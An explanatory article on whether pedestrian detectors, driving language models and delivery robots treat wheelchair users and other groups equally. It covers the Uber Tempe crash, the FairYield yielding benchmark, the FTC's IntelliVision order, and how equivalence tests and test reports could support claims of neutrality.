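Several sensors can fail at once, as when a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), Serve's chief executive says the robot's three sensors usually catch each other's failures, but all three failed that day. The robot hit nobody, and detecting glass is a different problem from detecting an unusual body or wheelchair. Still, the number of sensors on a machine is weak evidence of its safety unless its maker also tests how often they fail together.

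### The Uber crash and the cost of changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US transport safety board, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away.

The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software combined their readings to label each object. It then predicted the object's path from the object's previous positions and a typical goal for that label. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions. It also treated objects labelled "other" as stationary.

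The table shows the labels and predictions the NTSB found in the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the lane next to the car and standing still |
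| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it did not predict that she would be in the car's way. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car could still have stopped in time when the "bicycle" label first appeared. The car was about 48 metres from her and needed about 42 metres to stop within the braking limits Uber had set.

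Other design choices then kept the car from braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show.

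According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving software did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it could still predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never labelled Herzberg as one. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports a broader limit, that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

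An audit that accepts a box with any label would have counted Herzberg as detected, while one that requires the label "person" would have counted her as missed. Neither would have recorded that the label kept changing. Switching between "pedestrian" and "cane user" may be harmless if the car treats both alike, but switching between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" can change the car's prediction of where someone will go.

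This was a single crash, so it provides no evidence about differences between groups. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes. But other systems could have similar problems with wheelchair users, because Zhang and colleagues' network often confused wheelchairs with two-wheeled vehicles.

Disabled campaigners in London have raised the same concern about driverless taxis. Uber launched 15 of them there in September 2026, each with a safety driver. In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, Giles (2026) quotes the artist and programmer Joseph Wilk as saying that the technology often mistakes wheelchairs for bikes. Wilk gives no figures, and no company seems to have replied publicly to his claim. The research makes it plausible, but only tests of the cars themselves could show how often the mistake happens and whether it affects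 their driving.

The campaigners also see possible benefits. Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disability rights organisation, told Giles that some taxi drivers wrongfully refuse to take guide dogs, a risk that driverless taxis would remove.

### Whether a machine chooses to stop

Driving software can detect and track a person correctly and still fail to give way. The decision to give way has become more relevant to fairness because some researchers want general-purpose AI models to make driving decisions, hoping that the models' broad knowledge will help in unusual situations. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models stop equally often for different pedestrians. Their work was partly motivated by a study which found that American drivers were less likely to stop for Black pedestrians,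 who therefore waited 32% longer to cross.

The FairYield benchmark has one test for language models, which read text, and another for vision-language models, which also take images. Both tests start from 23,812 street images, each with a single labelled pedestrian.

For the text test, the researchers selected images of someone close to the car who began to cross in the next frame. An AI model described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers removed any mention of the person's gender and dropped every scene whose description implied that the car must stop, leaving 3,157. They then made many versions of each description, changing only the words for the pedestrian, such as "wheelchair user", "blind" or "elderly", and asked four models whether the car should stop.

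Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o had median stop rates of almost 100% across the groups. The fourth model, Qwen-3, had a median of about 70% and varied much more. It stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender, but for only 61% of those described as female.

All four models stopped less often for pedestrians described as "paralysed". Qwen-3 stopped for only 10% of them. Its three lowest rates among the disability descriptions were for "paralysed", "nonspeaking" and "ADHD", not "wheelchair user". Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of "paralysed" pedestrians, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability description. Mistral also stopped less often for several groups defined by disability or age.

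The models may have taken "paralysed" to mean that the person could not be crossing. That would be different from a general tendency to give disabled people less priority, but just as dangerous, because the person in the scene was about to cross. This interpretation can't explain the low rate for people with ADHD. Testing "paralysed and using a wheelchair" could help distinguish between the two explanations.

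Some of the other differences are tiny, such as GPT-4o's stop rates, which differed between some religions by about 0.5 percentage points, or about 16 of the 3,157 scenes. Yoldas and colleagues found such differences statistically significant, but so many comparisons would be expected to produce some significant results by chance. Qwen-3's differences are far too large to be explained by chance.

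The image test works differently because it is hard to find photographs that differ only in who the pedestrian is. The researchers first asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop to let them cross safely. When the model answered yes to both, they asked separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity, disability and other traits appeared to be. They then grouped the pedestrians by the model's labels for these traits and compared stop rates between the groups.

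The table shows each model's median stop rate across these groups, along with one of the differences reported in the paper.

| Model | Median stop rate | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | Female 35%, male 28% |
| SPHINX | 15% | Black 20%, White 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | Fair white skin 7%, dark skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | Indian 50%, most other ethnicities below 4% |

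The low stop rates are alarming in themselves, since the models' earlier outputs indicated that the car needed to stop, and a model this inconsistent would be unsafe for everyone.

The differences between groups are harder to interpret because the models labelled every trait themselves and nobody checked the labels. If a model tends to label people as dark-skinned in dark images and also stops less often in the dark, its stop rate for people it labels dark-skinned will be lower even if skin tone has no effect on its decisions. The direction of the differences also varied between models, with SPHINX stopping more often for people it labelled Black than for those it labelled White. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that this test can be influenced by the scene and is less robust than the text test.

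FairYield tests decisions, so it provides no miss rates. The models answered yes-or-no questions about still scenes and never controlled a car. Yoldas and colleagues chose small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, partly because large ones are hard to run inside a car. The exception was GPT-4o, which they used only in the text test because it refused to guess people's traits from images. Larger or specially trained driving models could behave quite differently.

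Removing personal details from the text before the model decides could help, since on average the models stopped more often without them. The model that described the scenes included one such detail, the pedestrian's gender, 258 times without being prompted to.

### Delivery robots that block the way

In the best-documented incidents between delivery robots and disabled people, the robot seems to have stopped in the wrong place rather than failed to detect someone.

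In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when a Starship robot blocked the ramp to the pavement. In an account republished by the National Center on Disability and Journalism, Ackerman describes still being in the street when the traffic light turned green, then climbing the kerb beside the ramp in a panic. Martines (2019) reports in *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, was once stuck behind a Starship robot on a ramp for three traffic-light cycles.

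The university paused the robots' testing, and Starship apologised. Moss reports in *Food robot testing has resumed* that the company issued a new statement later the same day, without an apology, saying that video showed Ackerman passing the robot "without stopping". She may still have had to climb the kerb to get past. Starship also changed the robots' map to leave more room at that crossing, and testing resumed within the week. The change suggests that the problem was where the robot waited. A perfect person detector would not have prevented this problem unless the robot was also programmed to keep the ramp clear.

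In West Hollywood in September 2025, a Serve delivery robot repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. It then stopped suddenly, and Chaney hit it. In Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the company says that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way made the robot block him instead. It says the robot then stopped, which is its "fail-safe state", because it sensed a pedestrian close by.

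If this account is right, the robot detected Chaney but predicted his movement badly. Its emergency stop also contributed to the collision, because he was accelerating to get around it. A robot that stops just in front of a moving scooter becomes an obstacle, even though stopping is often the safest choice for a car approaching a pedestrian. Serve said it would improve the robots' navigation.

There seem to be no later well-documented collisions with wheelchair or scooter users, but complaints about robots continue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chicago petition against the robots has received more than 1,000 entries describing incidents. Obstruction was the most common theme in the early responses, according to CBS News. People who sign such a petition are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, so the entries can't show how often incidents happen or whether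 disabled people face more of them. Measuring either would require records of the robots' trips and the people they encountered.

### Deaths, crash data and test dummies

Wheelchair users were already more likely to be killed by vehicles before automated driving became common. *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) estimated that crashes killed 528 pedestrians in wheelchairs from 2006 to 2012. The rate was 2.07 deaths per 100,000 wheelchair users per year, 36% higher than the 1.52 for the general population.

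The total is an estimate because the records were incomplete. A federal database of fatal crashes, based on police reports, included 185 wheelchair users' deaths. News stories reported 107, of which 37 were also in the database, so the database included about 35% of the deaths in the news. If it also included 35% of all wheelchair users' deaths in crashes, the total would be about 535. A correction for small samples lowers this to 528, with a margin of error from 409 to 647.

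The excess was among men in wheelchairs, who died at a rate of 3.95 per 100,000, compared with 2.15 for men in general. Women in wheelchairs had a slightly lower rate than women in general, but the difference was not statistically significant. These rates are per person, so if wheelchair users spend less time near traffic than others, their risk per kilometre is higher than the rates suggest.

In 76% of the crashes, the records showed no attempt by the driver to avoid the collision. BMJ's *US pedestrian wheelchair users third more likely to die in car crashes* (2015), a summary of the study, adds that police reports described the wheelchair user as not visible enough in 15% of cases. These figures concern human drivers, so they are not evidence of a gap in camera systems, but they suggest that automatic braking could save many wheelchair users if it detects them.

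Automatic braking could also save lives in both groups while increasing the relative difference between them. Suppose it prevents half of the deaths among people it detects, and it detects 95% of pedestrians in general but only 80% of wheelchair users. The death rate would fall from 1.52 to 0.80 for pedestrians in general and from 2.07 to 1.24 for wheelchair users. Wheelchair users' rate would then be 56% higher than the general rate, up from 36%.

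Crash data from driverless cars can't yet show whether this is happening. Waymo's public data separate crashes with pedestrians from those with cyclists, but they don't seem to divide pedestrians by gender, skin tone or mobility aid. Even if they did, few wheelchair users would be likely to appear in one company's data. Wheelchair users accounted for about 1.5% of US pedestrian deaths in Kraemer and Benton's estimate, and if their share of injuries is similar, a record of 100 injured pedestrians would include only one or two of them. Records can also omit the wheelchair. The federal database contained 252 of the deaths Kraemer and Benton identified, but 67 of those entries didn't note that the person used a wheelchair.

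Track tests with dummies can check everything from detection to braking without waiting for real crashes. But the US rule on automatic emergency braking, issued in 2024, specifies only an adult and a child pedestrian dummy. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has used dummies representing adult and child pedestrians, a cyclist and a motorcyclist. None of these dummies represents a wheelchair user, so a car can do well in the tests without having to brake for one.

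## What a claim that a system is neutral would have to show

Makers and operators of camera systems sometimes call them neutral or unbiased, and usually support this by describing how the software works or what its developers did. Such a description can be accurate even if the system misses wheelchair users twice as often as other people. To support a claim of equal treatment, they need miss rates for each group, from a test large enough to rule out a gap that matters.

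### "It doesn't recognise faces"

From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) used AI to analyse live images from security cameras at Willesden Green Underground station. The software alerted staff to events such as a person on the track or a wheelchair user entering the station. *Smart Stations*, TfL's review of the trial, lists design principles that include "NO facial recognition is performed" and the blurring of all faces in stored images.

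Software that doesn't identify anyone can't mistake one passenger for another, but it can still detect some people less reliably than others. All eight detectors in Li and colleagues' street audit missed children more often than adults, though none of them recognised faces.

A privacy promise can also change during a project. When TfL extended the trial, it approved unblurring the faces of people suspected of fare evasion so that staff could spot repeat offenders. The statement about facial recognition may have remained true, since the plan relied on staff recognising people, but passengers could no longer count on all faces being blurred.

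### "It uses no demographic data"

Almost every person detector receives only pixels, with no field for age, gender or disability. This includes detectors for which audits found large gaps between groups. A detector's errors can still correlate with those traits, because people's size, clothes and posture vary with them.

At Willesden Green, the software flagged people who followed someone else through a ticket gate without paying. TfL soon noticed that many of the alerts were for adults travelling with children, and that these spiked at school travel times. The software had singled out families without needing any information about age. TfL then set it to ignore people shorter than the gate, in effect using height as a substitute for age.

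France found a similar problem when it tested video analysis around the 2024 Olympics. According to an independent committee's evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), the software used in stations sometimes mistook people sitting beside luggage for objects. The committee warned that this could lead to closer surveillance of homeless people if someone misused the system.

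Airport body scanners show what can happen when a machine takes a demographic input. Officers at US airports used to press a button for male or female before each scan, and the software compared the scan with the expected result for that sex. It could raise a false alarm at the chest or groin of a transgender passenger, who then faced a pat-down. In 2022, the US Transportation Security Administration announced new software that doesn't need the button. A person-detection camera has no such setting for an officer to get wrong or for a critic to ask the maker to remove, so only testing can reveal a difference in how well it detects different groups.

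Some makers instead say they trained the software on a diverse set of people. This is a sensible step, but it doesn't show that the software detects everyone equally well. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of errors on darker-skinned people in training, the performance gap between skin tones barely changed.

### The IntelliVision case

In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, challenged claims of this kind by IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software for home security panels. The company advertised that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people, with altered copies of their images making up the rest, and that the company had no evidence for its claim about bias.

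IntelliVision settled on the terms described in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). The company may not misrepresent how well its face recognition works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. Before making any claim about accuracy or lack of bias, it must have results from competent and reliable tests, conducted objectively by qualified people using methods that experts generally accept. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions.

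No court decided whether the allegations were true, and the order covers only one company's claims about face recognition. But the rule behind it, that advertisers need evidence before making a claim, also applies to companies that sell pedestrian detectors.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, supported the case but refused to define "bias" as unequal error rates. In a concurring statement, he listed other possible definitions, including ones based on the developers' intentions or on how carefully they tried to avoid artificial disparities. Because IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, he argued, it needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might take from its words, including equal error rates across race and sex. Under this reasoning, a maker that advertises an "unbiased" detector needs more evidence than one that claims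 similar miss rates for men and women in daylight.

The FTC approved the final order 5-0, and Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias* lists it as in force since 13 January 2025. The FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp*, is still labelled "Pending", although its text describes the order as final.

The FTC's order against IntelliVision seems to remain in force, but the agency's priorities have changed. In December 2025, it set aside a 2024 order against the AI company Rytr, partly because it considered that order a burden on innovation. In August 2026, it announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims, which can challenge practices that harm one group more than another, even without proof of intent. It also modified obligations from three earlier cases, but IntelliVision's was not one of them.

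Under the August policy, the FTC would not act against a company merely because its detector missed dark-skinned people more often. The policy leaves the ban on deceptive advertising in place, so the FTC could still act if the company advertised the detector as free of racial bias without evidence.

### "We found no significant difference"

Finding no significant difference may only mean that the test was too small. To show that any gap is small, a company needs an equivalence test. The tester first sets the largest acceptable gap, such as 2 points in either direction, then measures the gap and calculates a 90% confidence interval around it. The detector passes only if the whole interval lies within the limit. This amounts to testing separately that the gap is not above 2 points and that it is not below −2, with a 5% risk of error in each test.

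The table shows how two tests, each with an assumed miss rate of about 20%, can measure the same 1-point gap and lead to opposite conclusions.

| People in each group | 90% interval for the gap | Statistically significant? | Shown to be within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −3.2 to 5.2 | No | No |
| 20,000 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |

The larger test shows that there is probably a gap and that it is less than 2 points. A company that reported only "no significant difference" would look better with the smaller test, so it would have an incentive to test fewer people.

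The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / d²

Here p is the miss rate and d is the limit. The value 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly passing a detector at 5%, and 1.282 gives a detector with no true gap an 80% chance of passing (80% power). With a miss rate of 20% and a limit of 2 points, n is about 6,850. If the true gap is 1 point, the test needs about 19,800 people in each group, because the result has less room to vary before it crosses the limit.

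Wheelchair users are much harder to recruit than other pedestrians, so a tester might use a very large comparison group. That at best halves the number of wheelchair users needed.

| Limit on the gap | People in each group | Wheelchair users, with unlimited others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 27,400 | 13,700 |
| 2 points | 6,850 | 3,430 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 550 |
| 10 points | 270 | 140 |

Published samples are far too small to show that a gap is within 2 points. Zhang and colleagues' real images show 264 people in wheelchairs and 1,230 others. Even if no one appears twice, a test of that size could be expected to show only that the gap between the two groups is within about 8 points.

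The Graz crossroads test has 1,660 appearances of wheelchair users, but from at most 34 volunteers. If results for the same volunteer had a correlation of 0.5, those appearances would carry about as much information as 67 separate people. *SAFER-Activities* has 8,324 appearances, which is more than 6,850, but it also shows the same people repeatedly, was recorded in a laboratory and has no comparison group.

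Some comparisons by gender are large enough to support a claim of neutrality. Li and colleagues' daytime images include roughly 7,100 people labelled as men and 5,700 labelled as women. For a detector with the audit's average daytime miss rates, the 90% interval for the difference between men and women would be about −1.0 to 1.2 points, within a 2-point limit. This is fairly strong evidence that such a detector would find men and women about equally often in those images. The evidence does not cover night images, where the average gap was larger.

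Testing in pairs can reduce the number of people needed. The tester could film a wheelchair user and a standing person at the same spot in the same light, then compare the two results. If the detector found both or missed both in 90% of pairs, about 2,140 pairs would be enough to test against a limit of 2 percentage points on the difference in detection rates.

Recruiting that many people would be expensive but possible. Sony AI spent about $380 per participant on FHIBE, its collection of photographs of consenting volunteers. At that price, 3,430 wheelchair users would cost about $1.3 million. Filming them on real streets would cost more, but a large carmaker could afford it, and several companies could share the footage.

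How large a gap in miss rates to allow is a judgement about safety, and statistics can't settle it. When miss rates are low, a small gap can still be a large ratio, so the tester should also set a limit on the ratio. The tester should set both limits before seeing the results, because otherwise a company that measures a gap of 4 points can decide that 5 is acceptable.

### What the London and French evaluations measured

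Public trials could provide some of the missing evidence, because the operators have real passengers and hours of video. In TfL's trial at Willesden Green, a station with no lift, staff wanted to know when a wheelchair user arrived so that they could help. TfL reports 59 wheelchair alerts but doesn't say how many wheelchair users the software missed. That would be a very good result if 60 had come through the station, but it would mean missing about half of them if there had been 120. The published totals also include simulations by staff, so some of the 59 alerts may not have been for passengers.

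The main text of the review does not break down errors by gender, skin tone or disability. TfL could count misses because its team watched recordings to find fare evaders the software had not detected, then used those cases to improve it. The same method would have produced a miss rate for wheelchair users, though probably from too few people to compare with other passengers.

In France, the operators denied that their use of the software was biased, and the Paris transport company RATP said it had observed no bias so far. The Comité d’évaluation also mentions the argument that the software detects all kinds of intruders, including the company's own staff in the tunnels. But software can detect some people of every kind and still miss one kind much more often.

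The committee identified no discriminatory use either, but its section on discrimination deals mainly with where the operators put the cameras. For example, they chose stations because of large gatherings or busy connections, not because of who lived nearby. This is useful evidence about which people the operators watched, but the section gives no error rates by group, so it doesn't show whether the software detected everyone equally often.

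The committee also describes how hard it is to measure false negatives, the events the software should have flagged but didn't. An evaluator who can't count these can't calculate a miss rate for passengers overall, let alone for one group. France's rights defender, an independent official, warned that the software might treat equipment disabled people need as a forbidden object. A test with wheelchairs, walkers and crutches could check this.

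In a summary, the French Senate judged the results too limited to justify either making the technology permanent or abandoning it.

### "It is certified"

A certificate helps support a claim of neutrality if the certifier tested how well the system detects different groups of people. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, covers how an organisation runs its AI work, including how it assigns responsibility and handles risks. A company can meet the standard without publishing any miss rates. The tests behind the safety ratings that carmakers advertise don't include a pedestrian dummy representing a wheelchair user.

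Face recognition has better-developed standards than person detection. ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, sets out how to measure differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also tests many companies' algorithms, so the FTC could check IntelliVision's advertising against the results. The company claimed one of the highest accuracy rates in the world, but its software was not among the hundred best that the institute had tested, according to Ferguson. These tests do not cover person detectors, and there seems to be no comparable public test that reports results by group.

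Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require providers of those systems to examine their data for biases that could affect people's safety or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, their instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups. These duties don't apply directly to pedestrian detection in cars.

British public bodies must consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, and disabled people. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not done enough to check whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The same duty covers a transport authority that buys person-detection cameras. A supplier's assurance that the cameras are neutral may not be enough to meet it.

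The United States has moved in the other direction. In June 2026, the Transportation Department said its civil rights regulations would prohibit only intentional discrimination, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). Under that reading, a gap in miss rates would not violate those regulations unless it was intentional.

### Should error rates be equal?

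Equal miss rates are easy to understand and measure, but a maker can reach them by making a detector worse for some people. This partly happened when Zhang and colleagues added training images of wheelchair users. Suppose one detector misses 10% of everyone, and another misses 4% of standing pedestrians and 7% of wheelchair users. The second is unequal but safer for both groups, so a city should prefer it and then ask the maker to lower the miss rate for wheelchair users.

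Equal miss rates can also lead to unequal harm. An older person hit by a car is more likely to die than a younger one hit at the same speed. If the risk of death is twice as high, the car's camera would have to miss older people half as often to put both groups at equal risk. Similarly, a traffic light that extends the green phase for people who need it can miss a fast pedestrian without harm, but missing someone who uses a walking frame could leave them in the middle of the road when the light changes.

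A safety test should measure any gap in detection between groups, whatever its cause, because a pedestrian's risk doesn't depend on the developer's intentions. The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, since it may come from an old camera or from the way one group dresses at night. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* makes the same general point, that differences in outcomes can have innocent causes, and also argues that penalising them pushes businesses to make decisions based on race.

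The second point applies to some remedies more than others. Giving errors on one skin tone more weight in training requires a decision based on race or gender, but using a camera that works better in the dark does not, and it helps everyone. A company can also measure a gap without promising to eliminate it.

Some people would rather not be detected by a surveillance camera. At Willesden Green, the software that alerted staff to people who had fallen also alerted them to rough sleepers and beggars. It generated 1,953 alerts for people who had sat on a bench for longer than ten minutes, a trigger intended to help prevent suicides. Such an alert could bring help to someone in distress, but it could also bring unwanted attention to someone with nowhere else to sit. A detector that found every group equally well would bring that unwanted attention more reliably.

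However, inaccurate software is a poor way to protect people from surveillance. They can't choose when it misses them, and the same fault could leave them unnoticed on the track. An operator that wants to spare people unwanted attention can switch off the bench alert and keep the track alert. For surveillance, an audit should also compare how often each group triggers unnecessary alerts, because low miss rates don't help a parent whom the software keeps wrongly reporting for fare evasion.

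### What an adequate test report contains

The IntelliVision order is a good starting point. The company must record the dates, methods and results of all its tests, and the source and number of both the images and the different people in them. It must also record any editing of the images, such as changes to the lighting, and any information it collected on demographics and skin tone. Finally, it must keep anything that calls the results into question. A report on a person detector would need more detail:

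- **System tested:** the software version, camera and confidence threshold, which should match the product on sale.
- **People:** the number of different people in each group, how the tester recruited them, and whether they described themselves or a labeller guessed. Users of wheelchairs, walkers, crutches and canes need separate counts.
- **Exclusions:** how many people the tester left out because they were small, partly hidden or hard to label, and the miss rate among them.
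- **Scoring rules:** whether the box should include the wheelchair, and whether a person labelled "rider" or "bicycle" counts as found. People who got no box should be counted separately from those with a badly placed box or the wrong label.
- **Results:** each group's miss rate and the gap with its margin of error, separately for day and night and for different distances in metres.
- **Limit:** the largest acceptable gap, when and why the tester chose it, and the result of the equivalence test. For groups that are too small, the report should say that the test could not settle the question.
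- **Effect on the machine:** how many people the system never detected on video, how long it took to detect the others, and whether the car or robot then acted correctly.
- **Changes:** which software updates would require a new test.

A maker with such a report could replace "unbiased" with a claim buyers can check. The maker might state, for example, that in daylight, at up to 40 metres, the system missed 4.1% of 3,500 wheelchair users and 3.6% of 20,000 other pedestrians. The 90% interval for that gap would be about −0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, so the detector would pass a 2-point limit. The claim would cover only wheelchair users in daylight, and the maker would need another test before making the same claim about night-time or about people with canes.
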